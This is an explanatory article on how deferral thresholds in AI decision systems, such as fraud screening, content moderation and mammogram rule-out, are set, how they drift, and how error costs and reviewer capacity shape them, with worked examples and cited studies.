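# Deferral thresholds in deployed AI systems: who sets them and how they drift

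## What a deferral threshold is

Many organisations run AI systems that settle some cases on their own and pass the rest to a person. Payment companies screen transactions for fraud this way, online platforms screen posts, and breast-screening programmes have tried it on mammograms. Passing a case to a person is usually called deferral. Most of these systems give every case a score, and the deferral threshold is the score at which a case moves between automatic handling and human review. Medicine uses the term "operating point" for the threshold in use together with the error rates it produces.

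A scored case can end in human review, automatic action or automatic clearance. For example, the payments company Stripe sells a fraud-screening service, Radar, that scores card payments from 0 to 99. By default, elevated risk starts at 65 and high risk at 75. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a sample payment that scores 68, between the two thresholds. Radar lets it through and queues it for the merchant's staff to check. Another sample payment scores 92, and Radar blocks it before it reaches the card network. A third scores 23 and goes through without review.

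Stripe offers the review queue only on some plans, though, and allows elevated-risk payments by default. A merchant without the queue has the same threshold of 65, but no person reviews the payments above it, so Stripe automatically allows a payment that scores 68.

### Two thresholds with a review band between them

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, give the general form of this layout. Cases below a lower threshold get an automatic "no", cases at or above an upper threshold get an automatic "yes", and a person reviews everything in between. The review band sits in the middle because automatic decisions are least reliable there. If a case has probability p of being fraud, the better automatic decision is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. This reasoning assumes that the reviewer is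 never wrong and that both kinds of error are equally bad. If one kind is worse, the band moves.

Screening systems differ in how they use thresholds. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, most of them simulations on past examinations. In a Danish simulation, the software cleared examinations that scored below 5, recalled women whose examinations scored above 9.989, and left the rest to two radiologists. One Swedish simulation had only the lower threshold. The software cleared examinations that scored 3 or less, and two radiologists read the rest. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the software cleared nobody automatically.

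Online platforms often set the upper threshold at the confidence level where they remove a post. According to *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a study by the British communications regulator Ofcom, a platform may take a post down at once when its classifier is confident enough that the post breaks the rules. Posts it flags with less confidence wait for a moderator and often stay visible in the meantime. Moderators usually don't see a post unless a classifier or a user has flagged it.

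The threshold usually sits outside the model. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to reviewers. An engineer can therefore change the threshold without changing the model, or replace the model and keep the same threshold. Some cases also go to a person regardless of their score. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes AI-led enforcement in which people still make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account.

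### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without a person. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines both with a selection function g, which equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it does not. Coverage is the average of g. Selective risk is the average of (error × g), divided by coverage.

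Ten invented payments show how the two measures change when the upper threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.70. Each payment's score is its estimated probability of fraud, and the system clears any payment that scores below 0.20.

| Score | Truth | Upper threshold 0.90 | Upper threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Legitimate | Cleared | Cleared |
| 0.04 | Legitimate | Cleared | Cleared |
| 0.08 | Legitimate | Cleared | Cleared |
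| 0.15 | Fraud | Cleared (error) | Cleared (error) |
| 0.35 | Legitimate | Review | Review |
| 0.55 | Fraud | Review | Review |
| 0.72 | Legitimate | Review | Blocked (error) |
| 0.81 | Fraud | Review | Blocked |
| 0.93 | Fraud | Blocked | Blocked |
| 0.97 | Fraud | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Coverage** | | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| **Selective risk** | | 1 of 6 (17%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

The move cuts the reviewers' work from four cases to two, but one honest customer loses a payment that a reviewer might have saved. Selective risk excludes the reviewers' mistakes, so it is not the error rate of the whole operation.

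The same trade-off appears on real data. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It mislabeled about 6.5% of the pictures when it had to label them all. With a target error of 1%, it answered for 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered for 96% and got 4.9% wrong. Plotting the error rate against the share of pictures answered gives a risk-coverage curve, and whoever sets the threshold picks a point on it. Their method guarantees with 99.9% probability that the error rate stays within the target, provided new cases come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

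Scores are calibrated when stated confidence matches actual frequency, so that about 90% of cases scored 90% are right. The ten fraud scores in the table add up to 4.62, close to the five actual frauds, but ten cases are far too few to test calibration. Calibrated scores let an operator forecast the effect of changing a threshold, because clearing a payment with score p is a mistake with probability p, and blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Over the ten payments, lowering the upper threshold raises the expected number of automatic errors from 0.39 to 0.86.

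A model can be accurate without being calibrated. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose true risk of lung cancer is 30%. The prediction "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor who knew the risk was 30% might choose different care. Calibration alone doesn't make a model good either, since a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one patient from another.

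Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* defines the Radar risk score as the probability that a payment leads to a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning. If that were literally true, about two in three payments scored 68 would lead to one of these outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with a default that allows them. The score probably works better as a ranking. A ranking is enough to place a threshold, but someone has to count outcomes to learn how often payments scored 65 are fraudulent.

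### Selective classification and learning to defer

In selective classification, a model may abstain when its confidence is low. Abstention means only that the system gives no answer, whether or not a person then takes the case. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applications, where the unanswered ones could go to a banker or to a slower, more expensive model. The paper compares 18 methods on 44 datasets and finds that none is clearly best, so there is no standard best way to measure a model's confidence.

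Learning to defer also considers how likely the person is to be right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea with the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on a rare form without pigment. A selective classifier would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derived the rule for the setting where all errors count equally and the expert's time is free: defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. If the model is 70% sure and the doctor is right on 60% of such cases, this rule keeps the case with the model, while a selective classifier with a threshold of 80% would pass it on. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches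 can be made equivalent when the person's expected error is the same on every case.

Reviewers' accuracy can depend on which items the system defers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify sets of deferred items. People who received a very lopsided set were less accurate on the more common class than people who received a more balanced set, whichever class was more common. Changing the threshold can therefore change reviewers' accuracy as well as their workload.

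Developers usually train these systems on a fixed dataset with a correct answer for every case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a deployed setting in which human answers arrive late and only for the cases the system deferred, so the system gets no correction on the rest. One way to partly fill that gap is below-threshold testing, in which people review a sample of cases that scored just short of the threshold for review.

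The cutoffs in the payment and mammography examples apply to the model's score alone. The people who run the system have to judge whether the reviewer would do better than the model.

### Why "higher" and "lower" mislead

A bank's monitoring software sends investigators the transactions that score above an alert threshold. If the bank raises that threshold, investigators see fewer cases. If a platform lowers its removal threshold, its software deletes more posts with no moderator involved. Raising the bank's threshold and lowering the platform's both count as loosening, because more cases end without human review or the system acts on weaker evidence.

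| Threshold | Direction that loosens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bank alert threshold | Up | Fewer transactions reach an investigator |
| Platform removal threshold | Down | Software removes posts on weaker evidence |
| Mammogram clearance threshold | Up | More examinations skip the radiologist |
| Minimum confidence for an automatic answer | Down | The system answers more cases itself |

With two thresholds, a narrower review band means fewer cases for people to check, whichever edge moved.

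Loosening a deferral threshold can make a system stricter towards customers. For example, Stripe offers merchants a risk setting called "Maximize protection", which blocks payments likely to draw an early fraud warning. A merchant who chose it would reasonably say that the shop had tightened its fraud controls. But if the setting blocks payments on weaker evidence than before, it loosens the deferral threshold.

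### Who can move the number

The model developer can change what a threshold does by retraining the model, because the same payment may then get a different score. The vendor supplies a default threshold, and customers often keep it. One of the larger studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, which covered 275,900 screening examinations, used the vendor's cutoff unchanged. The deploying organisation can usually override the default, although it may not be obvious which organisation that is. For example, when a marketplace takes payments for many small merchants, Stripe lets the marketplace control the fraud rules, leave them to the merchants or share control. If the marketplace keeps control, the merchants can see that a rule blocked a payment but cannot see the rule.

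An operations manager in the deploying organisation may move the threshold to keep the queue within review capacity, the number of deferred cases that people can examine properly in a given time. An executive can have the same effect by changing the budget. Ofcom gives the example of a platform that aims to review everything its classifiers flag with at least 80% confidence. With fewer moderators, the 80% figure would have to rise. A regulator may impose a limit or order a change, though Ofcom said in 2023 that each platform had to decide for itself what error rates were acceptable.

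End users sometimes have some control too. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 German screening sites where the software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the viewer that showed the tags, and they read every examination either way.

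Software can also change a threshold automatically. Radar has an optional feature that blocks more payments when Stripe detects a fraud attack on a merchant, then restores the merchant's usual setting afterwards.

### Three ways a threshold loosens

Somebody can loosen a threshold deliberately by choosing a new number or setting, and can, at least in principle, see the likely effect first. For example, when a merchant changes its risk setting, Stripe shows an estimate of the fraud blocked and the payments accepted, based on the last four months of payments.

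A threshold can also loosen through many small revisions. Suppose the upper threshold for the ten invented payments goes from 0.90 to 0.70 in ten steps of 0.02. Eight of the steps change no outcome. The step to 0.80 blocks a real fraud and lowers selective risk from 17% to 14%, so it looks like an improvement. Only the step to 0.72 does visible harm. By the end, the reviewers get half as many cases as before, though no one proposed that change.

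Finally, a threshold can loosen even if the number stays the same, because the data, the model or the reviewers change. If nine in ten payments scored 0.90 used to be fraudulent and only seven in ten are now, a block at 0.90 now rests on weaker evidence. Threshold drift is gradual change in a threshold, either through repeated revisions to the number or through changes around a fixed number. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, in a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 sites, a shift in the data made it necessary to recalibrate the threshold. The system's output did not affect care in that trial. Such a shift can also tighten a threshold.

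## Setting the threshold from error costs or a risk limit

An organisation can calculate a deferral threshold from what mistakes and reviews cost it. It can also set a maximum error rate and look for a threshold that keeps errors within that limit. The cost approach goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an item.

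### Chow's rule

Chow assumed that all errors cost the same and that declining to answer costs a smaller, fixed amount. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" when it is below c, and declines in between. With c = 0.2, it declines when that probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. This range disappears once c reaches 0.5, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

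When a person takes over the declined cases, the fixed amount has two parts, the price of the review and the damage from the reviewer's own mistakes. Let q be the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision, r the cost of a review and e the chance that the reviewer gets the case wrong. On average, the automatic decision costs q × L and the review costs r + e × L. Deferring is cheaper when

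q × L > r + e × L, which is the same as q > r/L + e.

Suppose a wrong decision costs £50 (L), a review costs £2 (r) and reviewers err 2% of the time (e). Then r/L + e = 0.04 + 0.02, so the system should defer any case with more than a 6% chance of error. A case with a 10% chance of error costs £5 on average if the system decides it and £3 if a person does. At a 3% chance of error, the automatic decision costs £1.50 on average and the review still costs £3.

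| Change to the example | Defer above |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Reviewers never err | 4% |
| Reviewers err 10% of the time | 14% |
| A review costs £4 | 10% |
| A wrong decision costs £500 | 2.4% |

The threshold never falls below the reviewers' own error rate, however expensive mistakes become. When the system is less likely to be wrong than the reviewers are, a review costs money and makes a wrong decision more likely.

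The formula can also be used to work out the error cost implied by an existing threshold. If a firm with the same reviewers and the same £2 review defers only when the chance of error is above 10%, it is acting as though a wrong decision cost £25. A manager may find it easier to judge whether £25 is about right than whether 10% is. The calculation needs at least one known cost, because £500 errors with £20 reviews give the same threshold as £50 errors with £2 reviews. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) showed more generally that the cost terms are partly redundant once a system may decline to answer, so its decisions alone are not enough to determine the costs.

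Hu also derived the rule for errors with different costs, which gives two thresholds. Suppose a payment has probability p of being fraud, clearing a fraud costs £200, blocking an honest payment costs £20, and a perfect reviewer costs £2. Automatic clearance is cheapest when 200p is less than 2, so when p is below 1%. Automatic blocking is cheapest when 20(1 − p) is less than 2, so when p is above 90%. The reviewer takes everything in between. If a review cost more than about £18, automating every case would be cheaper.

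The reviewer's mistakes move the upper threshold much more than the lower one. If the reviewer errs on 2% of frauds and 2% of honest payments, the lower threshold rises from 1% to 1.2%, while the upper one falls from 90% to about 75%. Payments near the upper threshold are mostly fraudulent, so the reviewer will occasionally release a fraud, which costs £200 each time.

### Reviewers who are better at some cases than others

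A single reviewer error rate of 2% is misleading if reviewers find some kinds of case much harder. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed cost of declining with the decision-maker's loss on the particular case, and Mozannar and Sontag let the cost of asking for a review vary too. In the formula, e and r then depend on the case. Suppose the reviewers in the £50 example err on 1% of disputes about stolen cards and 20% of disputes about refunds. The firm should then defer stolen-card disputes above a 5% chance of error and refund disputes above 24%. Under the single 6% threshold, a refund dispute with a 15% chance of error would go to a reviewer who is more likely than the system to get it wrong.

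The simplest way to build a deferral rule is to train the model as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare that prediction with the first model's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example where this fails. The data contain two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the model can only draw straight boundaries. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and fits neither well. A model trained together with the deferral rule can fit the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. However, such a model may be poor on the cases it learned to defer, so an operator who later widens its coverage could get a much higher error rate than its past record suggests.

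Joint training is not always possible, for instance when an organisation has bought its model from a vendor. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) studied both joint training and a two-stage version, in which the existing model stays fixed and only the deferral rule is trained. Their costs can differ by expert and by case. With several experts, the rule compares the model with whichever expert is most likely to be right, but training can go wrong in ways that are not visible from the rule. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) analysed a method that rewards only one correct expert per case. This lowers the scores of other experts who were also right, so a specialist in rare cases may stop receiving those cases. The paper's alternative estimates each expert's accuracy separately.

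All of this depends on data about reviewers that many organisations probably lack. Mozannar and Sontag assume a sample in which every record contains the case, the correct answer and the expert's decision. The correct answer has to come from a source other than the reviewer, such as a later chargeback or biopsy, because if the reviewer's decision is recorded as the correct answer, the reviewer's measured error rate will be zero. The sample also has to include the kinds of case that the system currently settles alone, or there will be no data on how reviewers handle them.

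Estimating even an average error rate takes a fair amount of data. If a reviewer makes 10 errors in 500 cases, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%. In the £50 example, the threshold could then be anywhere from 5% to 7.6%. Estimating a separate rate for each kind of case multiplies the data needed. Madras and colleagues found real decisions so hard to obtain and evaluate that they simulated their decision-makers, one accurate, one highly biased and one inconsistent. They suggest that pooled decisions from many people could replace data on a particular reviewer, which would help only if those people make similar mistakes.

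### Limiting the error rate or fixing the coverage

Some costs are very hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask readers to imagine pricing the moment when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that errors and reviews may not even share a unit. They set out two versions that do without a price for review:

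- Fix a maximum selective risk and get as much coverage as possible within it.
- Fix a minimum coverage and get the lowest selective risk possible at that coverage.

Franc and colleagues proved that both versions lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The system answers when a case's expected error is below a cutoff, declines when it is above, and may choose at random when it is exactly at the cutoff. The choice of version therefore changes which number the organisation has to specify and what happens when conditions change.

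A limit on selective risk applies to the average error rate across the cases a system decides, so individual cases can carry a much higher risk. Suppose a system decides 950 easy cases with a 0.5% chance of error each and 50 hard ones with a 10% chance each. The expected error rate is 0.975%, which meets a 1% limit, but under the £50 calculation the 50 hard cases would go to a person. If the number of easy cases doubles, the system can decide 105 hard cases without review, instead of 52, and still meet the limit.

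Fixing coverage, the share of cases the system decides, is technically easier than setting the threshold from error costs or a risk limit. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. To have the system decide 80% of cases, a team takes a held-out sample, finds the confidence score that 20% of cases fall below, and uses that score as the threshold. The sample doesn't need correct answers, which helps a team with few reviewers, but the team can then set the threshold without ever learning the system's error rate.

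### Finding a threshold that meets a risk limit

Suppose a test sample contains 1,000 cases that the system would accept at some threshold, and it gets 10 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be higher, because another sample might have contained 15 errors. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.7%. If the true rate were that high, only 5% of samples this size would contain 10 or fewer errors. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the team would need to find no more than four errors in 1,000 cases. Even if it found no errors, it would need at least 299 cases.

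Geifman and El-Yaniv built this bound into an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk. It takes a trained model, a confidence score, a labelled sample, a risk limit and an allowed probability of failure, and it works as follows:

1. Sort the sample by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle case as a trial threshold.
3. Count the errors among the cases at or above it, and calculate the upper bound on their true error rate.
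4. If the bound is below the limit, try a lower confidence threshold, so that the system answers more cases. If not, try a higher one.
5. Halve the remaining range each time until the search ends, then report the last threshold and its bound.

A sample of 5,000 cases takes 13 rounds, and each round adds a chance that a lucky sample makes the error rate look lower than it is. The algorithm therefore divides the allowed probability of failure by the number of rounds. If the allowed probability is 5%, each bound has to hold with about 99.6% confidence, which raises the bound for 10 errors in 1,000 from 1.7% to about 2.2%.

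In the photograph test, the threshold chosen for the 1% limit gave an error rate of 0.79% on the half of the sample used to choose it and 0.92% on the other half, with a bound of 0.99%. A team aiming for exactly 1% on the first half might well have exceeded it on the second. The algorithm can produce a bound far from the limit if the confidence score ranks cases badly, so someone has to check the bound as well as the threshold.

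*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the same problem as a set of statistical tests. The team lists candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, it calculates how likely the observed number of errors, or fewer, would be if the true risk were above the limit. It keeps the thresholds for which this probability is small enough and can choose any of them, such as the one with the most coverage. If none passes, the method returns no threshold.

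Testing many candidates needs a correction because bad thresholds sometimes pass by luck. A test at the 5% level can pass a bad threshold up to 5% of the time, so with 20 independent tests of bad thresholds, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 64%. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases, so their tests aren't independent and the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed probability by the number of candidates, which is safe but very strict. With 1,000 candidates and a 10% allowance, each threshold has to pass at the 0.01% level.

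Angelopoulos and colleagues got better results from fixed-sequence testing. A team using this method decides the order of the tests before looking at the data, normally from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and stops at the first failure. Every test can then use the full allowance. If the starting threshold is very strict, the sequence may end at the first test because too few cases are accepted to pass. With a 1% limit and 95% confidence, a threshold that accepts fewer than 299 cases will fail even with no errors.

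Both methods give a guarantee for only one search. If a team draws a fresh sample every month and repeats the search at the 5% level, each search has up to a 5% chance of choosing a threshold that exceeds the risk limit. Over a year of independent searches, the chance of this happening at least once could reach 46%. A team that keeps the loosest threshold it has ever obtained will tend to keep one that passed because of a lucky sample.

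### Comparing confidence scores

Before setting a threshold, an organisation may have to choose between several models or confidence scores. Researchers often compare them by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages selective risk over every level of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this average gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Such an error counts at nearly every level of coverage, and at low coverage it makes up a large share of the few cases included. A system's score on this measure can get worse when its accuracy or ranking improves.

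They propose a measure called generalised risk, which divides the number of undetected errors by all cases instead of only the accepted ones. When they tested 13 confidence scores on six datasets, averaging generalised risk instead of selective risk substantially changed the scores' rankings on five. They still consider selective risk suitable for describing a system at one chosen threshold.

Generalised risk also helps to spot a loosened threshold. In the previous section's example of ten invented payments, lowering the upper threshold to 0.80 reduced selective risk, although the system still made the same single mistake. Generalised risk stayed at 10%. Loosening a threshold on the same cases with the same scores can add undetected errors but can't remove any, so generalised risk never falls.

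### A rule-out threshold for mammograms

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to breast screening in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They asked what would happen under "rule-out", in which software clears the lowest-risk mammograms and no radiologist reads them. They used Mirai, an open-source model that estimates one-year cancer risk, to score 114,229 screening examinations from a single institution between 2006 and 2023. Within 12 months of their examination, 864 women (0.76%) were diagnosed with cancer. The records also showed which women the radiologists had recalled, so the researchers could tell which cancers the ordinary process had caught.

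The paper starts with the number of cancers among the examinations ruled out and corrects it twice. At a cutoff of 0.20, the software rules out 85,220 examinations, 223 of them from women with cancer. The radiologists had already missed 82 of these cancers, so ruling out the examinations would add 141 missed cancers. The radiologists had also missed 66 cancers among the examinations they would still read. They might now find some of those, with fewer examinations to read and a higher proportion of them showing cancer. If they found 30%, or about 20, the net increase in missed cancers would be 121. The paper divides the three counts (223, 141 and 121) by the number of examinations ruled out to get the gross, net and adjusted net false omission rates.

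The researchers calculated these figures for cutoffs up to 0.85 in steps of 0.01. The table shows a selection, with the last three columns worked out from their counts. A minus sign means fewer missed cancers than under ordinary care.

| Cutoff | Readings saved | Cancers ruled out | Of these, caught in ordinary care | Net change in missed cancers if radiologists find 10% more | 30% more | 70% more |
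|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 | −13 | −42 | −101 |
| 0.03 | 21% | 17 | 11 | −3 | −32 | −88 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | +17 | −9 | −60 |
| 0.09 | 53% | 109 | 65 | +55 | +34 | −8 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | +134 | +121 | +95 |
| 0.30 | 84% | 315 | 205 | +201 | +194 | +178 |
| 0.50 | 94% | 475 | 344 | +342 | +339 | +332 |

"10% more" means 10% of the cancers that radiologists had missed among the examinations they would still read. Bernstein and colleagues compare two cutoffs in detail. The 0.05 cutoff is roughly where the net change reaches zero if radiologists find 30% more. The 0.20 cutoff maximises Youden's J, a standard statistic equal to sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) plus specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) minus one. They call this cutoff "mathematically optimal".

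That optimum still depends on how the two errors are weighted, because Youden's J treats one percentage point of sensitivity as equal to one point of specificity. In this group, one point of sensitivity is about 9 cancers and one point of specificity is about 1,134 women without cancer. Maximising J therefore treats leaving one cancer unread as being as bad as making radiologists read 131 healthy examinations. A screening programme could accept that weighting, but it should do so knowingly.

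The other cutoff depends on how many extra cancers radiologists would find, which nobody has measured. Raising the assumed percentage from 10% to 70% raises the break-even cutoff from about 0.03 to 0.09 and the saving in readings from 21% to 53%. If radiologists found no extra cancers, no cutoff that saved any readings would break even. The researchers say their percentages are hypothetical and recommend an experiment in which radiologists read the same images with and without rule-out at several thresholds, since the extra detection probably varies with the threshold.

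Rule-out would also spare some women a needless recall, 2,444 at the 0.05 cutoff and 5,803 at 0.20. But radiologists may recall more healthy women if they know the software has selected the examinations they are reading. The study does not model this effect or break its results down by age or breast density, and its main results treat all cancers alike, whatever their stage. For a programme that wants to use the framework, the most useful figure may be the number of additional cancers missed per reading saved as the cutoff rises. Between 0.05 and 0.20, rule-out newly misses one cancer that radiologists had caught for every 397 readings saved. Going from 0.20 to 0.30 saves another 10,859 readings and newly misses 64 such cancers, or one for every 170 readings.

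### When the assumptions fail

Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. If a model reports a 5% chance of error on cases where the true chance is 15%, the firm in the £50 example will automate decisions that cost it £7.50 each on average, when a review would have cost £3. Hu accepts that exact probabilities may never be available in practice. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* explains that the rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on, so mistaking 0.88 for 0.96 does no harm when the cutoff is 0.80.

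A more serious problem is a case unlike anything in the training data, because the model may give a wrong answer with high confidence. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish these novel cases from ambiguous ones, which resemble the training data but fall where the classes overlap. Chow's rule deals with ambiguous cases. Novel cases may need a filter that compares each input with the training data before the model makes a prediction. They can come from broken sensors or from people trying to mislead the model, which is an important concern in fraud detection.

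The risk-limit methods don't need calibrated scores, but they do need a labelled sample drawn from the same population as future cases. A score that ranks cases badly reduces coverage without breaking the guarantee. If the population shifts, the guarantee no longer holds.

They also need independent cases. Suppose the 1,000 accepted payments came in 100 batches of ten, and all ten errors came from one batch sent by a single fraud ring. The sample is then closer to one failure in 100 than ten in 1,000, and the upper bound is about 4.7% instead of 1.7%. Fraud and spam often arrive in batches like this, so a bound that treats every case as independent will tend to be too low.

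Costs are also usually uncertain. If the firm only knows that a wrong decision costs between £20 and £200, its threshold could be anywhere from 12% down to 3%. A risk limit avoids this calculation, but somebody still has to justify why 1% is acceptable and 2% is not. Bernstein and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily justify, on economic or ethical grounds, the relative values a cost calculation needs. Their zero-change cutoff instead uses ordinary care as the standard. This is easier to defend, but it assumes that the present number of missed cancers is acceptable.

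### Whose costs count

The £50 in the example is the firm's own cost. Suppose a wrong decision also costs the customer £150, perhaps because a frozen account leads to a missed rent payment. The full cost is then £200, and the threshold falls from 6% to 3%. Cases with a chance of error between 3% and 6% are cheaper for the firm to automate, even though reviewing them would lower the combined cost to the firm and its customers. If each review also causes a delay that costs the customer £4, the full cost of a review is £6, and the threshold rises to 5%.

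A deferral threshold can reduce the total number of missed cancers and still cause some women to lose a diagnosis they would otherwise have received. At the 0.05 cutoff for mammograms, if radiologists found 30% more cancers, about 39 women would gain a diagnosis that ordinary care had missed, but another 30 would lose one that it had caught.

Averages can hide differences between groups in the same way. A 1% limit is compatible with an error rate of 0.5% for 95% of people and 10.5% for everyone else. Lenders and colleagues warn that letting a system abstain can widen such gaps if it mainly removes errors for the majority. Their method also checks for decisions that seem discriminatory, partly by comparing each person with similar people from a favoured group. It can pass a suspicious decision to a reviewer even when the model is confident. If the decision is both suspicious and uncertain,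 the method reverses it automatically, so some of the people it is meant to protect have their decisions changed without human review.

Sending more of a group's cases to human reviewers doesn't necessarily help that group. Madras and colleagues argue that if the reviewer is more biased against the group than the model is, the model should defer that group's cases less often.

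## Fitting the threshold to the number of reviewers

The 6% cutoff in the £50 example depends on a reviewer always being available. Suppose the firm handles 100,000 cases a day, of which 8,000 have more than a 6% chance of error, but its 50 reviewers can each properly check only 100 a day, or 5,000 in total. If 5,000 of the cases have more than a 10% chance of error, raising the cutoff to 10% reduces the number sent for review to what the reviewers can check.

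The system then decides the other 3,000 cases itself. If they average an 8% chance of error, it gets 240 wrong. Reviewers would have got 60 wrong, so the change adds 180 errors a day, which cost £9,000. The firm saves £6,000 a day on reviews but loses £3,000 a day overall. It may not notice, because the saving appears in the staff budget immediately, while the errors may appear only weeks later, as chargebacks or complaints, or not at all.

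The table compares four of the firm's other options for the 8,000 cases, assuming that the 5,000 riskiest average a 20% chance of error.

| Response | Cases reviewed | Errors per day | Cost of reviews and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire enough reviewers for all 8,000 | 8,000 | 160 | £24,000 |
| Raise the cutoff to 10% | 5,000 | 340 | £27,000 |
| Same staff check faster and err 5% of the time | 8,000 | 400 | £30,000 |
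| Review in order of arrival and automate the overflow | 5,000 | 565 | £38,250 |

Faster checking is better than a higher cutoff only if the reviewers' error rate stays below 4.25%. Letting the system decide the overflow cases is the worst option because reviewers spend time on cases just above 6% while the system decides some that are far riskier. A firm can do this by accident if its software releases cases that have waited too long.

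### The implicit price of a review

At the 10% cutoff, errors on a borderline case cost £5 on average if the system decides it and £1 if a reviewer does. By leaving the case to the system, the firm acts as though a review cost £4, when it costs £2. The implicit price of a review is L × (cutoff − e), where L is the cost of an error and e is the reviewers' error rate. It is £2 at a 6% cutoff, £3 at 8%, £4 at 10% and £9 at 20%.

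Economists call the extra amount a shadow price. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026), which is about choosing whom to treat on a limited budget, describes it as the marginal value of relaxing the constraint. For the firm, one more review avoids £4 in errors, so hiring saves money as long as a review costs less than that.

Each new reviewer saves the firm less than the one before. The firm needs 30 more reviewers, at £200 a day each, to check all 8,000 cases. The first would take cases with close to a 10% chance of error and save nearly £400 a day, while the thirtieth would take cases close to 6% and save little more than their own pay. If the firm could only get agency staff at £3 a review, it should stop hiring when the cutoff reaches 8%. If the recruits cost £2 a review but got 5% of cases wrong, they would be worth using only on cases above 9%.

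*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) uses "capacity-matching threshold" for the threshold at which demand equals capacity. In its model, this threshold is best when capacity is the binding limit. That makes 10% a reasonable choice for a manager who can't hire, but someone else in the firm may be able to. Reporting the implicit price next to the actual one would show that person what the shortage costs.

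### Letting cases wait

Delay is a workable response only to a temporary shortage. With 8,000 cases coming in and 5,000 going out, the backlog grows by 3,000 a day, and after 20 days it amounts to 12 days' work. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the standard condition for a stable queue:

(arrivals × share deferred) / (number of reviewers × reviews per reviewer) < 1

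In the example, the ratio is 1.6 at the 6% cutoff. At 10% it is exactly 1, which still doesn't meet the condition. The number of deferred cases varies from day to day, and reviewers can't use a quiet Monday to check cases that arrive on Tuesday, so a backlog builds up even if arrivals match capacity on average.

Waits get long well before a team is fully busy. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is 4 times the length of a review when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 9 times at 90% and 19 times at 95%. Cases wait much less when a large team shares one queue, but the wait still climbs steeply near full capacity. A firm that wants short waits has to hire a few more reviewers than the average workload requires or set the cutoff slightly above 10%.

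Recovery can also take longer than the shortage. Five days at the original rates leave 15,000 cases waiting. If the firm then raises its capacity to 9,000 cases a day while 8,000 arrive, it needs 15 days to clear the backlog.

### Ranking cases and reviewing the top ones

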